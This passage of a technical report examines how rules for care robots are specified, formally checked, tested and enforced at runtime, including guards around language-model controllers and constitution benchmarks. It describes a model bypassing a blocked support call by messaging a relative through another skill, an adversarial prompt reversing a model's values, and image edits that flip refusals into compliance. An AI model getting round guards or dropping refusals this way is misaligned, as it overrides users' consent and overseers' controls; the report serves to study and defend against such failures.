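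People can also break the assumptions. The ALMI rules refer to one person's assent, so if a visitor falls and the resident calls out "no, she's fine", R3 does not determine whose answer counts.

Engineers in safety-critical industries record such assumptions in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, insert results from FDR, PRISM and Isabelle into these arguments automatically. When the software changes, the tools can repeat the proofs, so an old pass doesn't remain as evidence for a new design. For R3', an assurance case could pair the proof with evidence for each of the four conditions:

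| Condition | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The rule means what people intended | Users, carers and a lawyer have approved a table of cases |
| The robot registers what happens | Detection rates for real falls, and recognition rates for answers from similar users |
| The robot behaves as the model does | The longest measured time from detection to a connected call |
| The home fits the assumptions | Regular test calls over the home's actual connection |

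Recording an assumption lets a reviewer see it and disagree with it, but doesn't make it true. The textbook example that Yan and colleagues reproduce includes the assumption "All hazards have been identified", which is about as hard to establish as the safety claim it supports.

### Controllers that learn their behaviour

This report has so far covered robots whose decisions an engineer can draw as a diagram. Vision-language-action models, which are single large networks that turn images and instructions into movements, have no such diagram. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes them as usually opaque and unpredictable.

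A verifier can in principle prove that a neural network will not produce a forbidden output for any input in a given set. It does this by searching for an input that would produce one and showing that none exists. This problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) say in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that the large models now used in robots are far beyond what existing verifiers can handle.

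Besides speed, another problem in checking normative rules is defining the inputs they apply to. An engineer can easily define the set of inputs in which an obstacle is less than 30 centimetres away, but nobody can write a formula that covers every image of a person on the floor. R3 also depends on what happened over the previous four minutes, so checking single images wouldn't be enough.

Corsi and colleagues avoid verifying the large network by dividing the controller in two. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors and selects the movement. The verifier checks only the small network, but it covers every value the large model could pass on, so the result holds even if the large model misinterprets the scene.

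In the simulated tasks, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's possible inputs, taking from 23 seconds to 55 minutes. The certificate is statistical, and in the main simulations it gave 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. For uncertified inputs, separate software checks each movement and replaces any that is unsafe. With this protection the simulated robots had no safety violations, but the version based on a vision-language-action model completed 68.2% of its tasks instead of 80.1%.

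A robot may spend much of its day in the uncertified part of its input space, so the share of certified inputs doesn't measure how much of the time it is safe. The method also covers only rules about simple readings, such as distances. Corsi and colleagues say that it can't yet handle the rule "don't put a glass near the edge of the table", and "ask before calling" is even harder to handle.

Robots that use a language model only as a planner are easier to check, because the planner writes out its plan before the robot moves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a method that turns each generated program into a finite model and checks the model against safety requirements. A pass covers only the program that was checked, and the planner may write a different one for the next request.

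Another option is to verify a small supervisory program placed between the planner and the robot's controls. In the model, engineers can let the planner request any action at any time. If the supervisor still blocks every forbidden action, the ban holds whatever the planner does. Bans are easier to guarantee than required actions, because a supervisor that can only block actions can't make the robot call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. To meet R2, the supervisor needs its own timer and its own access to the phone. It still depends on perception software to report the smoke or the fall.

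Some supervisors are themselves neural networks. *Pre-VLA* (2026) takes about 184 milliseconds on average to estimate whether a proposed series of movements is safe before the robot carries it out. It raised the average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 30.79% to 37.62%. However, its output is a confidence score, and a high score does not prove that the next movement is safe.

### What testing can show

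Testing works for any robot, including one nobody can model. It also covers the real camera and phone, and the code the diagram left out. Its results are statistical, and they are simple to calculate when the robot passes every test.

Let $p$ be the chance that the robot breaks a rule in one run. The chance of $n$ runs in a row without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

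$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% |

The first row comes from a real experiment, in which Corsi and colleagues ran their protected controller on a physical robot 18 times with no collisions, while 27.8% of unprotected runs ended in a collision. The protection seems to help, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about one in seven.

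A bound of 1% may also be too weak. If robots in many homes dealt with 10,000 falls a year, that bound would allow up to 100 violations a year. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take almost 300,000 runs without a violation. If each run took five minutes, a single robot would need nearly three years of continuous testing.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations that the robot will meet in use. If one actor falls 299 times on the same rug in good light, the bound applies only to that actor's falls under those conditions, and not to someone who slides slowly off a bed in the dark, because the tests could not have included such a fall. Similarly, Kamo and colleagues did not formally compare detection rates because their 74 falls came from only six people, and one person's falls tend to be alike.

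Changes to the robot also limit what old tests show. If a team finds a violation after 200 runs and fixes it, the count of runs for the new version restarts at zero. The same applies when the developer replaces the language model.

If testers judge R3 from the robot's own log, every fall the robot misses counts as a pass. They need a separate record of what happened, such as the video review Kamo and colleagues used.

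Model checking can already cover timing and priorities, so it makes sense to use the limited number of test runs to check perception and whether calls get through.

### Situations that nobody listed

Even if all four conditions hold, the robot may meet a situation that no rule covers, and the check then passes whatever the robot does. In 1950, Alan Turing gave the example of a faulty traffic light that shows red and green at once. Drivers have a rule for each light, but none for both together. Stopping may seem safest, he noted, but this could cause trouble later.

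Supporters of the SLEEC approach don't claim to have solved this problem, but they argue that the insufficiency check makes the gaps easier to discuss, because it produces an example whenever the rules allow a harm that people have named. A family can discuss such an example much more usefully than whether the rules are complete.

The software can't identify harms that people have overlooked. Suppose the robot calls an ambulance within its time limit, but the front door is locked. A check for "the person falls and nobody calls" still passes. The team can write a rule that unlocks the door, but only after someone thinks of "help arrives and can't get in". The new rule could also let in other people, and a burglar who knows the house could try to set off the fall detector. Each fix may reveal another gap. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to decide when a rule set is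 sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop.

Some developers respond to the same problem by moving away from written rules. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* describes methods that try to train safety judgement into the model, because no finite set of handwritten rules can cover the real world. One system pauses or asks for help when it is uncertain. This could help with the locked door, but relying on trained judgement brings back the problem of proving anything about a large network. A reasonable compromise is to keep written rules for the harms people have identified and use trained judgement for the rest, provided it can't override a rule.

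### Obeying the rules and caring well

Care ethics raises a deeper objection that would remain even if the rules were complete. In care ethics, morality is more about attending to particular people and their needs than about applying general principles. Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) names four elements of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, which includes noticing how the person reacts to the care. On this view, writing a rule means deciding in advance what a good carer has to find out by paying attention.

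A robot can obey R3 exactly and still respond less well than a good carer might. Suppose a woman has fallen and is frightened and embarrassed. The robot asks whether to call for help, she says no in a shaking voice, and it does nothing for four minutes. A good carer might have sat down beside her, realised that she was afraid of being sent to hospital, and offered to phone her sister. Adding a rule about sisters would not solve the problem, because the carer would be responding to this particular woman, and the next person may need something else.

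The objection also applies to Calinescu and colleagues' standard, which is that the robot should act like "a human moral agent following the applicable norms" who has similar information. A care ethicist could answer that good carers sometimes depart from the norms, and that knowing when is part of their skill. A passed check could make care worse if a care home used it as a reason to stop asking residents how they were being treated.

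Defenders of written rules can accept much of this. They don't claim that the robot cares about anyone, only that the rules set a minimum standard. Human care depends on minimum standards too, which is why hospitals require even attentive nurses to get consent and check doses. These rules protect patients when nurses are tired, and they don't stop nurses from being kind. The robot also has no reliable good judgement that rules could suppress. In the studies described earlier, language models controlling robots often carried out dangerous instructions, so a robot with rules should be compared with the same robot without them.

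This reply is convincing when the robot adds to human care, for example by watching for falls at night when nobody else is there. It is much weaker when the robot replaces a carer's visits, because the woman on the floor would then have lost someone who might have noticed why she said no. A proof that the robot waited the full four minutes would not make up for that loss.

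## Monitoring and enforcing the rules in operation

A check before deployment covers a model of the robot, and the real robot may behave differently because of a programming mistake or an update. Software that runs alongside the robot's controller can still apply the rules, because it works from the robot's actual behavior. A runtime monitor reports violations, and a runtime enforcer changes the robot's actions to prevent them. Neither can help if the rule is wrong or if the robot fails to detect an event the rule depends on, such as a fall.

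### The loop

An enforcer repeats four steps for as long as the robot is switched on:

1. It collects the latest events and measures.
2. It works out which duties and bans are in force, including any that began earlier and haven't ended.
3. It compares them with the action the robot plans to take.
4. It allows the action, blocks it, replaces it or reports a violation.

For the ALMI robot, with the original R2 and R3, the results might look like this:

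| Situation | Planned action | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| The person on the floor refused a call one minute ago | Call support | Blocks the call until the ban ends |
| The same | Bring a cushion | Allows it |
| The smoke alarm sounded 20 seconds ago and the robot hasn't called | Fetch the pasta | Replaces it with the call |
| The smoke alarm sounded 130 seconds ago and the robot hasn't called | Fetch the pasta | Reports a violation and makes the call anyway |

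Step 2 requires the enforcer to keep a list of open duties and bans, with the time each one ends, because the current sensor readings don't show, for example, that someone refused help a minute ago.

A robot can also apply the rules before it plans anything. Troquard and colleagues describe a robot that senses that the user is dressed and has asked it to open the curtains, infers that it ought to open them, and only then plans how. This works if the planner follows the inferred duties. A separate enforcer is more useful when nobody can be sure that it does.

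### Why bans are easier to enforce than duties

To enforce a ban, the software has to recognise the forbidden action and stop the command from reaching the phone or the motors. Doing nothing is nearly always possible, but a duty is harder to enforce because the robot has to be able to do what the rule requires. Xu and Fong make a similar point about computer security in *The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring*, where software that intercepts a program's actions can't enforce every policy about what the program must do later.

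With a time limit, the enforcer also has to start early enough. If a trigger occurs at time $t$, the limit is $d$ and the action takes at most $w$, the latest safe starting time is

$$t_{\text{start}} = t + d - w$$

R2 allows two minutes for the call. If placing a call can take 60 seconds, as in the dressing robot's design, the enforcer has to start within one minute of the smoke alarm. To leave time for a second attempt, it has to start immediately. Under the published repair of the smoke conflict, if the alarm sounds at the moment a person falls and refuses help, the ban ends after one minute, which is the last moment at which a 60-second call can start.

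If $w$ is longer than $d$, no software can enforce the rule. A robot that needs three minutes to fetch an inhaler from upstairs will always break a rule that requires delivery within two minutes, so the team has to move the inhaler or change the rule.

A monitor that waits for the deadline reports a failure too late to prevent it. For R3, the report arrives four minutes after the robot detects the fall. The report may still bring a carer, and it gives the developers a record of what went wrong, but a warning at the latest safe starting time would be more useful. The same timer can also start a fallback, such as a loud alarm, when the time limit runs out.

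### An enforcer for a rehabilitation robot

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an enforcer for SLEEC rules called SLEEC@run.time. It has three main components:

- The Monitor reads the robot's sensor data and turns it into the conditions that the rules use. For example, a room at 26 degrees or above counts as "too warm".
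- The Enforcer sends these conditions to a server that holds the rules and returns the resulting obligations.
- The Executor translates each obligation into tasks that the robot can carry out, such as alerting a nurse.

The server stores the rules as an Abstract State Machine, a formal model made of "if this condition holds, make this update" steps. A computer can run the model directly, so nobody has to rewrite the rules as ordinary program code. The robot's own behaviour manager carries out the tasks and drops its previous plans. It should switch only when the robot is in a stable state, because a robot can't safely abandon some movements halfway.

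As the paper describes it, this system gives the robot orders but doesn't check each action the robot plans. An obligation such as "do not share data" therefore protects the patient only if the behaviour manager treats it as a ban on sharing.

The rules use "if", "unless" and "in which case", with some additions. A rule can have a scope, such as training time or mealtime, outside which it doesn't apply. "After" sets a minimum delay, "within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" sets a fallback. A rule can also use "and" to join two actions in one response, which York's language doesn't allow.

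De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow an exercise programme and a strict diet. In one, the robot waits a minute after the patient stops exercising and then shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If they also have a physical problem caused by the exercises, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the rules in interviews, and their comments led to several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. One exception in that rule lets patients exercise in silence. The paper doesn't mention any patients or nurses taking part.

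### What the tests showed

The researchers generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions. They ran the test software on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, and the enforcer on a workstation connected to it by Wi-Fi. The enforcer produced the expected obligation in all 750 cases. The obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated change in conditions, with a range of 63 to 104. The Enforcer component accounted for 43.6 milliseconds of this average, including 1.68 for evaluating the rules. The researchers think the rest of the Enforcer's time was probably spent updating its stored information and setting up calls to the rule server.

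This delay is negligible for a two-minute limit. It matters more for physical contact, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels almost 4 centimetres in 76 milliseconds. Limits on force and speed need a faster mechanism close to the motors.

A further 5,500 tests used 110 artificial rule sets, with up to 60 rules and up to 20 clauses per rule. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the 39 rules written for a driverless car. The paper also reports an average delay of 0.113 milliseconds on an older laptop. This probably should be 0.113 seconds, since the rule server alone took longer than 0.113 milliseconds on the faster workstation.

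The perfect score shows that the researchers translated the rules correctly into the model, but not that a robot would obey them, because the test software simulated both the sensors and the robot's actions. The tests couldn't include a misheard answer or a nurse alert that never got through. The researchers also connected the enforcer to ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and demonstrated the exercise rule on it. The ARI prototype doesn't implement time limits, so we can learn little from the demonstration about rules like R2 and R3, where the deadline matters most.

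### Enforcing a rule that is wrong

An enforcer applies mistakes in the rules as reliably as everything else. The first of the nine rules covers the start of a training session, and its published version works like this for a patient who is ready:

| Conditions | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| The patient has no concern about privacy | Greet the patient and start |
| The patient cares about privacy | Close the door as well |
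| The patient cares about privacy and the room is too warm | Ask permission to keep the door open |
| As above, and "permission was not asked" | Do nothing |

On a warm day, a robot that hasn't yet asked a private patient for permission must do nothing. None of the other rules makes it ask, so the session never starts. If it has already asked, the rule makes it ask again. The drafters presumably meant "permission was already asked", and the mistake may be only in the printed table. Random testing would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a test can set "permission asked" to true, a state the robot could never reach by following the rules.

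The order of exceptions causes another problem. Like SLEECinFRET, the enforcer applies a later exception only if all the earlier ones hold. The mealtime rule tells the robot to remind a patient who isn't ready to eat, with exceptions, in order, for a patient who is asleep, in REM sleep, or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

If an at-risk patient is asleep but not in REM sleep, the enforcer has the robot wake them gently within five minutes and alert the nurse only if that fails. If the patient is in REM sleep, the robot alerts the nurse immediately, although the danger is no greater. Under York's reading, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases.

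A team could therefore check its rules with York's or Toronto's software and then have the robot enforce a different reading of them. The safest remedy is to write conditions that mean the same under both readings. Here, hypoglycaemia could have its own rule, which applies whether or not the patient is asleep.

### Monitors generated from FRET

Another group generates the monitor directly from the written rules. Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, describes an extension of FRET that turns a SLEEC rule into two programs in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from lists of facts. The first takes the robot's observations and works out its obligations. The second also takes the actions that the robot has performed, and reports any obligation without a matching action:

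```
violation_of_callSupport() :- callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().
```

This line means there is a violation if the robot has a duty to call support and nobody has observed it calling. The monitor only raises a warning and leaves the response to the robot or its operator.

The group presented this work at the TACAS conference as *Extending FRET with SLEEC Rules* (2026). Mirani and colleagues say that it covers neither scopes nor time limits, so every duty is due immediately. For R3, such a monitor would report a violation as soon as the robot detected someone on the floor, almost four minutes before the call was due. Developers could avoid these false alarms by keeping the timer in the robot's own software and passing the monitor a fact such as "the call is overdue", but the monitor wouldn't check whether the timer was correct. SLEECinFRET, by contrast, supports scopes and many kinds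 of timing but generates no monitor.

Bans also need care in this scheme. The duty to keep a window shut is named "not_open", and the monitor checks for a matching observation that the robot has not opened it. If nothing supplies that observation, the monitor will report a violation even though the window is shut.

The inference is fast. Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, in *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog*, computed the obligations for a million users in ten million rooms in about 12 seconds on a laptop. Adding rules slowed the program more than adding people, but it handled up to 1,000 rules in less than 15 minutes. No home needs this scale, so the missing time limits are a bigger obstacle than speed.

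### When two rules conflict in operation

Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard assume that the rules are consistent, but their first curtain program can give the robot conflicting duties. It opens the curtains on request if any listed user is highly distressed, and keeps them shut if any listed user is undressed and not distressed. These conditions can't both hold with one user. With two users, if a highly distressed man asks for the curtains to be opened while his wife is undressed and not distressed, the robot has a duty to open them and a duty to keep them shut. Datalog treats "open" and "not_open" as unrelated names, so it outputs both without reporting a conflict, and what the robot does depends on how it handles its list of tasks.

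SLEEC@run.time lets the developers state that the robot must never have a duty to open a door and a duty to close it at the same time. They can then search for violations by simulating the rules in advance. De Sanctis and colleagues don't say which duty the robot would follow if both arose during operation.

An enforcer can't avoid such a choice by waiting. If the smoke alarm sounds while a refusal is in force, staying silent for two minutes breaks R2. For R3, passing the decision to a human operator already means contacting someone about a person who has just said no. People therefore have to set the priority before deployment, in a form that the enforcer can use and reviewers can read beside the rules. For ALMI, the smoke alarm takes precedence over the refusal.

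Even with the repaired rules, the enforcer should call at the first smoke alarm rather than wait for the last safe starting time. If it waits, the person may fall and refuse help before the robot has called, which is the conflict described earlier.

### Changes after deployment

SLEEC@run.time lets the team upload new rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of the enforcer. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest using this for new surroundings and individual users' preferences. Their evaluation doesn't include replacing the rules partway through a task, so it doesn't show what happens to open duties. If the smoke alarm sounded a minute before the upload, the duty to call has to carry over to the new rules. The simplest precaution is to update the rules only when no duty or ban is open.

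A rule can become wrong when the household changes. The extended curtain program in the Datalog study checks only the person who asks. This is adequate while a woman lives alone, but once she has a roommate, the robot must still open the curtains if she is dressed and asks it to, even if the roommate is standing beside her undressed.

Calinescu and colleagues include controlled adaptation to changing requirements in their process and allow a return to earlier stages. How far back a team needs to go depends on what changed:

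| Change | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|
| The user picks a new time limit from values the team has already checked | A test that the enforcer has loaded the new value |
| The user wants a new rule or exception | All the checks on the rule set, the design check for that rule, and the enforcer's tests |
| Another person moves in | The search for exceptions and possible harms, then the checks for any new rules, and the recognition tests with that person |
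| The developer replaces the fall detector or speech recogniser | Detection and recognition tests, and the design check if the new software is slower |
| The developer changes the control software | The design check against every relevant rule, and the tests on the robot |
| The developer replaces a language model that chooses actions | All tests of the complete robot, including tests of the enforcer |

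In the second row, the design check covers only the new rule because earlier passes still hold if the design hasn't changed.

Adding an enforcer changes the design. Suppose the robot passed its check for R1, the mealtime reminder, and the team then installs an enforcer that interrupts everything when smoke appears. The robot might now deliver the reminder late, and the old proof doesn't cover this because its model had no enforcer. The team should add the enforcer to the model and repeat the check.

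### Guards around language models

De Sanctis and colleagues say their enforcer can work with any kind of controller, including one that has learned its behaviour. They haven't tested it with a language model. How well it would work with one probably depends on what the model sends to the robot.

If the model chooses from named skills, such as "call support" or "open curtains", an enforcer can easily compare each request with the rules before the robot acts. But the model may still reach a forbidden result through a different skill. After the enforcer blocks a call to the support line, for example, the model could use a messaging skill to tell the person's daughter about the fall. A rule that protects the refusal therefore has to cover every skill that can contact someone. If the model produces arm movements directly, the enforcer first has to recognise that a movement will open the curtains,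 which is a difficult perception problem.

A guard can fail to stop a forbidden action or block a proper one. In the simulations by Corsi and colleagues described earlier, the guard prevented every safety violation, but the robot based on a vision-language-action model completed about 15% fewer tasks than without the guard. Blocked proper actions may not account for all of this loss, since the unguarded robot may have completed some tasks unsafely. The guard dealt with physical hazards, so these figures can't be applied to rules about consent.

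For a care robot, wrongly blocking an action can be more dangerous than wrongly allowing one. A guard that blocked every phone call would stop all the calls that R3 forbids, but it would also stop the robot from calling for help when someone had asked for it. A useful test therefore needs people who refuse, people who agree and people who don't answer, with a separate score for each group.

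## The case for checking before deployment, and the decision to deploy

Checking rules and designs takes time that a robot maker could spend on trials in real homes. The argument for checking first has five premises:

1. Careful experts write faulty sets of rules.
2. People who read the rules miss faults that depend on timing.
3. The first people harmed by such a fault would be those who depend on the robot.
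4. A fault costs less to mend on paper than in a home.
5. Some of the faults would cause harm if nobody removed them.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise has good evidence. The specialists in the Toronto evaluation had already reviewed and agreed on their rules when the software found faults in all nine sets. Feng and colleagues also recorded how far each system had got in its development, which allows a rough comparison:

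| Stage | Systems | Rules | Real faults | Faults per 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 60 | 28 | 47 |
| Prototype | 5 | 134 | 36 | 27 |
| Deployed (ALMI) | 1 | 39 | 4 | 10 |

Ordinary development may remove many faults without special tools, though evidence from nine systems with different authors can't prove this. Three of ALMI's four remaining faults were situational conflicts. The label "deployed" is also doubtful for ALMI, since Calinescu and colleagues describe it as a prototype.

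The second premise is partly established. Reviewers missed twenty situational conflicts in the manual reviews, but nobody recorded how many faults they had caught by reading.

The third premise is plausible, but there are no injury figures for care robots to test it against. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, and falls are among the leading causes. No robots were involved, but someone who relies on a robot to call for help could be left without it if the robot fails to call. A user with cognitive impairments may also be unable to report the failure afterwards.

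The fourth premise holds for some faults more than others. If the robot has an enforcer that accepts new rules remotely, changing four minutes to one costs little at any time. Adding a missing ability after deployment may cost much more. ALMI's developers found on paper that the robot had to recognise an unresponsive person. A company that discovered this after selling 500 robots might have to replace hardware in 500 homes. No published project compares these costs.

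The fifth premise is the weakest, because a real contradiction in the rules may almost never arise in practice. Even the fastest robot cannot satisfy both the original R2 and R3 if the smoke alarm sounds within two minutes after a refusal. Suppose a home's alarm sounds once a month, independently of falls. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the chance of an alarm in a given two-minute window is about 1 in 21,600. If a company's robots dealt with 10,000 refusals a year, the conflict would arise about once every two years. The true rate is probably higher, because people hurrying towards a burning pan are more likely to fall, but a critic could still reasonably say that the team should work on the speech recogniser first.

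The best reply is that software can find this conflict in less than a minute, while missing it could lead to someone's death in a fire. That justifies checking the rules, but it is a weaker argument for checking the robot's design, which is much more demanding.

Field evidence could settle the question, but there doesn't seem to be any. Calinescu and colleagues' survey of the available methods mentions no trial that compared checked and unchecked robots in use. A cheaper first step would be to have two teams develop the same robot, one with the checking tools and one without, and then stage the same emergencies for both robots.

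### Can a small maker afford it?

Feng and colleagues spent about 140 hours developing, collecting and evaluating their nine rule sets, or about 16 hours per system. The paper doesn't specify whether this counts each participant's time separately. The groups had between two and five people, so the total could be as high as 80 hours per system, which is still a small part of the work of developing a robot.

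The design check is harder to afford. Getir Yaman and colleagues used models that came from engineers expert in formal modelling or were generated from RoboChart diagrams. Someone has to draw those diagrams and update them whenever the control software changes. Nobody has published how many hours this takes, so the objection that it costs too much for a small company remains open.

A small company can reduce the work by modelling only the software that handles emergencies and undressed users, and leaving out the mealtime reminders. Calinescu and colleagues also propose shared collections of normative requirements for particular kinds of system, so that each company wouldn't have to start from nothing. But any mistake in a shared collection would end up in every product that used it, so a shared collection needs more careful checking than a private one.

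A company that can't spare even the 16 to 80 hours for its rules probably can't afford proper trials with vulnerable people.

### Supervised trials and gradual release

In a supervised trial, a few people use the robot while a carer stands by. If the trial goes well, the company adds more homes and reduces the supervision. The trial could reveal within days that the robot mishears its users, that they hate being asked the same question every minute, or that an ambulance crew can't get through the front door. A formal check would find none of these problems unless someone had already thought of them.

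Trials are unlikely to reveal rare coincidences. Under the assumptions above, a trial with 100 refusals would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including the smoke conflict. The supervision can also hide failures. If the carer helps someone up after 30 seconds, nobody learns whether the robot would have called within four minutes.

A person with dementia may not fully understand the risk they are agreeing to, so the company has an ethical duty to first remove any faults that an hour's work at a desk could reveal. Checking the rules beforehand also makes a trial more informative, because the observers know exactly what the robot should do and by when.

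### Reporting and correcting incidents

Incident reporting covers every robot for as long as it is in use. It can reveal harms that no designer, user or lawyer imagined, and a correction made after an incident in one home can protect all the others. Because social robots encounter so many unusual situations, this is a strong argument for deploying them and learning from what happens.

Jindal and colleagues argue against waiting for reports of accidents caused by AI in the physical world, because the data are scarce and the harm to people is huge. Instead, they turn some existing injury records into test scenarios. The records come from a sample of about 100 American hospitals, which report around 500,000 injuries a year. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

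People who write SLEEC rules could use the same records to list harms for the insufficiency check. This would give them some of the benefit of incident reporting before anyone uses the robot.

Reports also miss incidents that nobody notices or records, such as most of the falls in the Japanese care facility described earlier, and a home has even fewer people to witness them.

### Constitutions that the robot's own model interprets

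In the most ambitious rival approach, developers write rules in ordinary English instead of a formal language. They put these rules, called a constitution, in the prompt of the AI model that controls the robot. The model then evaluates whether an instruction would violate them.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Google DeepMind, for using AI models to write such constitutions. The method starts with a photograph of an ordinary home or office. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes instructions for that scene, some of them harmful, and rules that would prevent the harm. To improve a rule, a model generates a case in which the rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats the process.

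Their benchmark, ASIMOV, asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene and compares the model's answers with people's. If the model has a constitution, the question is whether the instruction violates it. The researchers also ran an "adversary" version, in which the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

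| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement, adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main figure of 84.3% is the average of the two versions. In the normal version, the longest constitution in the table improved agreement by only about four percentage points and still left the model wrong about one time in eight. The comparison also favours the constitutions, because the model without one answered a vaguer question. The constitutions helped most when the model's own values had been reversed, which is useful protection against tampering. But the constitution with the best average is as long as a short novel,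 so few nurses or relatives would review it.

The best argument for a constitution is that it can cover situations nobody listed. If a model has general knowledge about chainsaws, nobody has to write a separate rule for every room where one might turn up. Anyone can read and edit a short constitution, and the model can interpret words such as "fragile" that SLEEC software treats as meaningless labels. Today's models are also much more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

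The drawback is that what the rules mean when they conflict also depends on the model. One generated constitution requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", but also not to hesitate to activate emergency systems if a situation becomes unsafe. These rules conflict when someone on the floor refuses help. The constitution sets no time limit and no priority, so the conflict, which R3 resolves explicitly, stays hidden until the robot encounters it.

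Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may conflict and leave detecting conflicts to future work. In a live demonstration, their system generated an objection to cutting a banana on the grounds that it was fragile. They describe the constitutions as research material, unsuitable for deployments that need safety guarantees.

### Newer models and steadier refusals

Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, their updated benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The models did worse when they had to apply stated limits to a picture, for example by pointing to the objects that a robot with a weight limit could safely lift. The models tested broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

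Those models are now a year old. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's July 2026 robot model makes significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They say the model stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close and restarts it when the area is clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this stopping feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The feature is also of limited use for a robot that dresses people, because the robot has to work close to them.

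Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with the new model. The benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain, which are all useful abilities for a care robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient because it tests how a model behaves but doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

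The most direct evidence about constitutions comes from Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*. They gave Gemini Robotics-ER 2 a written constitution and 1,121 tasks labelled unsafe in an earlier dataset. The model refused 846 of them. The researchers then used an image editor to add one everyday object to each scene, without making the task any safer, and asked again. For 20.2% of the refused tasks, at least one of the objects they tried made the model comply.

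Adding a single object to the picture usually had no effect, but on average it reversed a refusal 5.68% of the time. Repeating the question with the original picture did so only 0.24% of the time, so chance can't explain the difference. Objects from a fixed list reversed refusals nearly as often as objects chosen for the task. The refusals most likely to change concerned hazards that were clear only from the instruction and the scene together.

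The study examined written plans for edited pictures, so it doesn't show how often a real robot would cause harm, but it does reveal a weakness that formal rules don't share. A mug on the counter might confuse a robot's camera, but it can't change what R3 requires once the robot has detected a fall.

Constitutions also need to work throughout a task. Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals in their robot-arm experiments came partway through a task. Those experiments didn't use a constitution. They suggest that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. To follow R3, a model that behaved this way would need a separate timer and a prompt to look again.

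### What each approach catches

| Approach | Best at finding or preventing | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checks | Rare clashes of timing and priority | Misheard answers, harms nobody named |
| Supervised trials | Misheard answers, practical obstacles, things users dislike | Rare coincidences, failures that the supervisor prevents |
| Incident reports | Unexpected harms across many homes | Harms nobody notices |
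| Constitutions | Obvious hazards without a specific rule | Conflicts between its own rules, missed deadlines |

These approaches work best together. The formal checks should come first because they put nobody at risk and find faults that a trial would probably miss. Trials can then test the robot's perception and reveal harms the team hadn't considered, and incident reports can reveal further problems after release. A constitution can help with situations that no SLEEC rule covers, as long as the model can't use it to override one.

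### The danger of a reassuring certificate

A critic may object that a certificate makes people careless. A care-home manager who reads "formally verified" could reasonably take it to mean "safe", and might cut the night staff. The dressing robot passed its check against a faulty fall rule, so this worry is well founded. Nobody seems to have measured whether certificates have this effect on care-home managers.

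In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that safety tests of whether an AI model follows rules and gives correct yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether it understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark includes 540 tasks in which the situation develops over time.

Dropping the check wouldn't solve the problem, because a manager could read just as much into a successful trial. It is better to make the certificate specific. For example:

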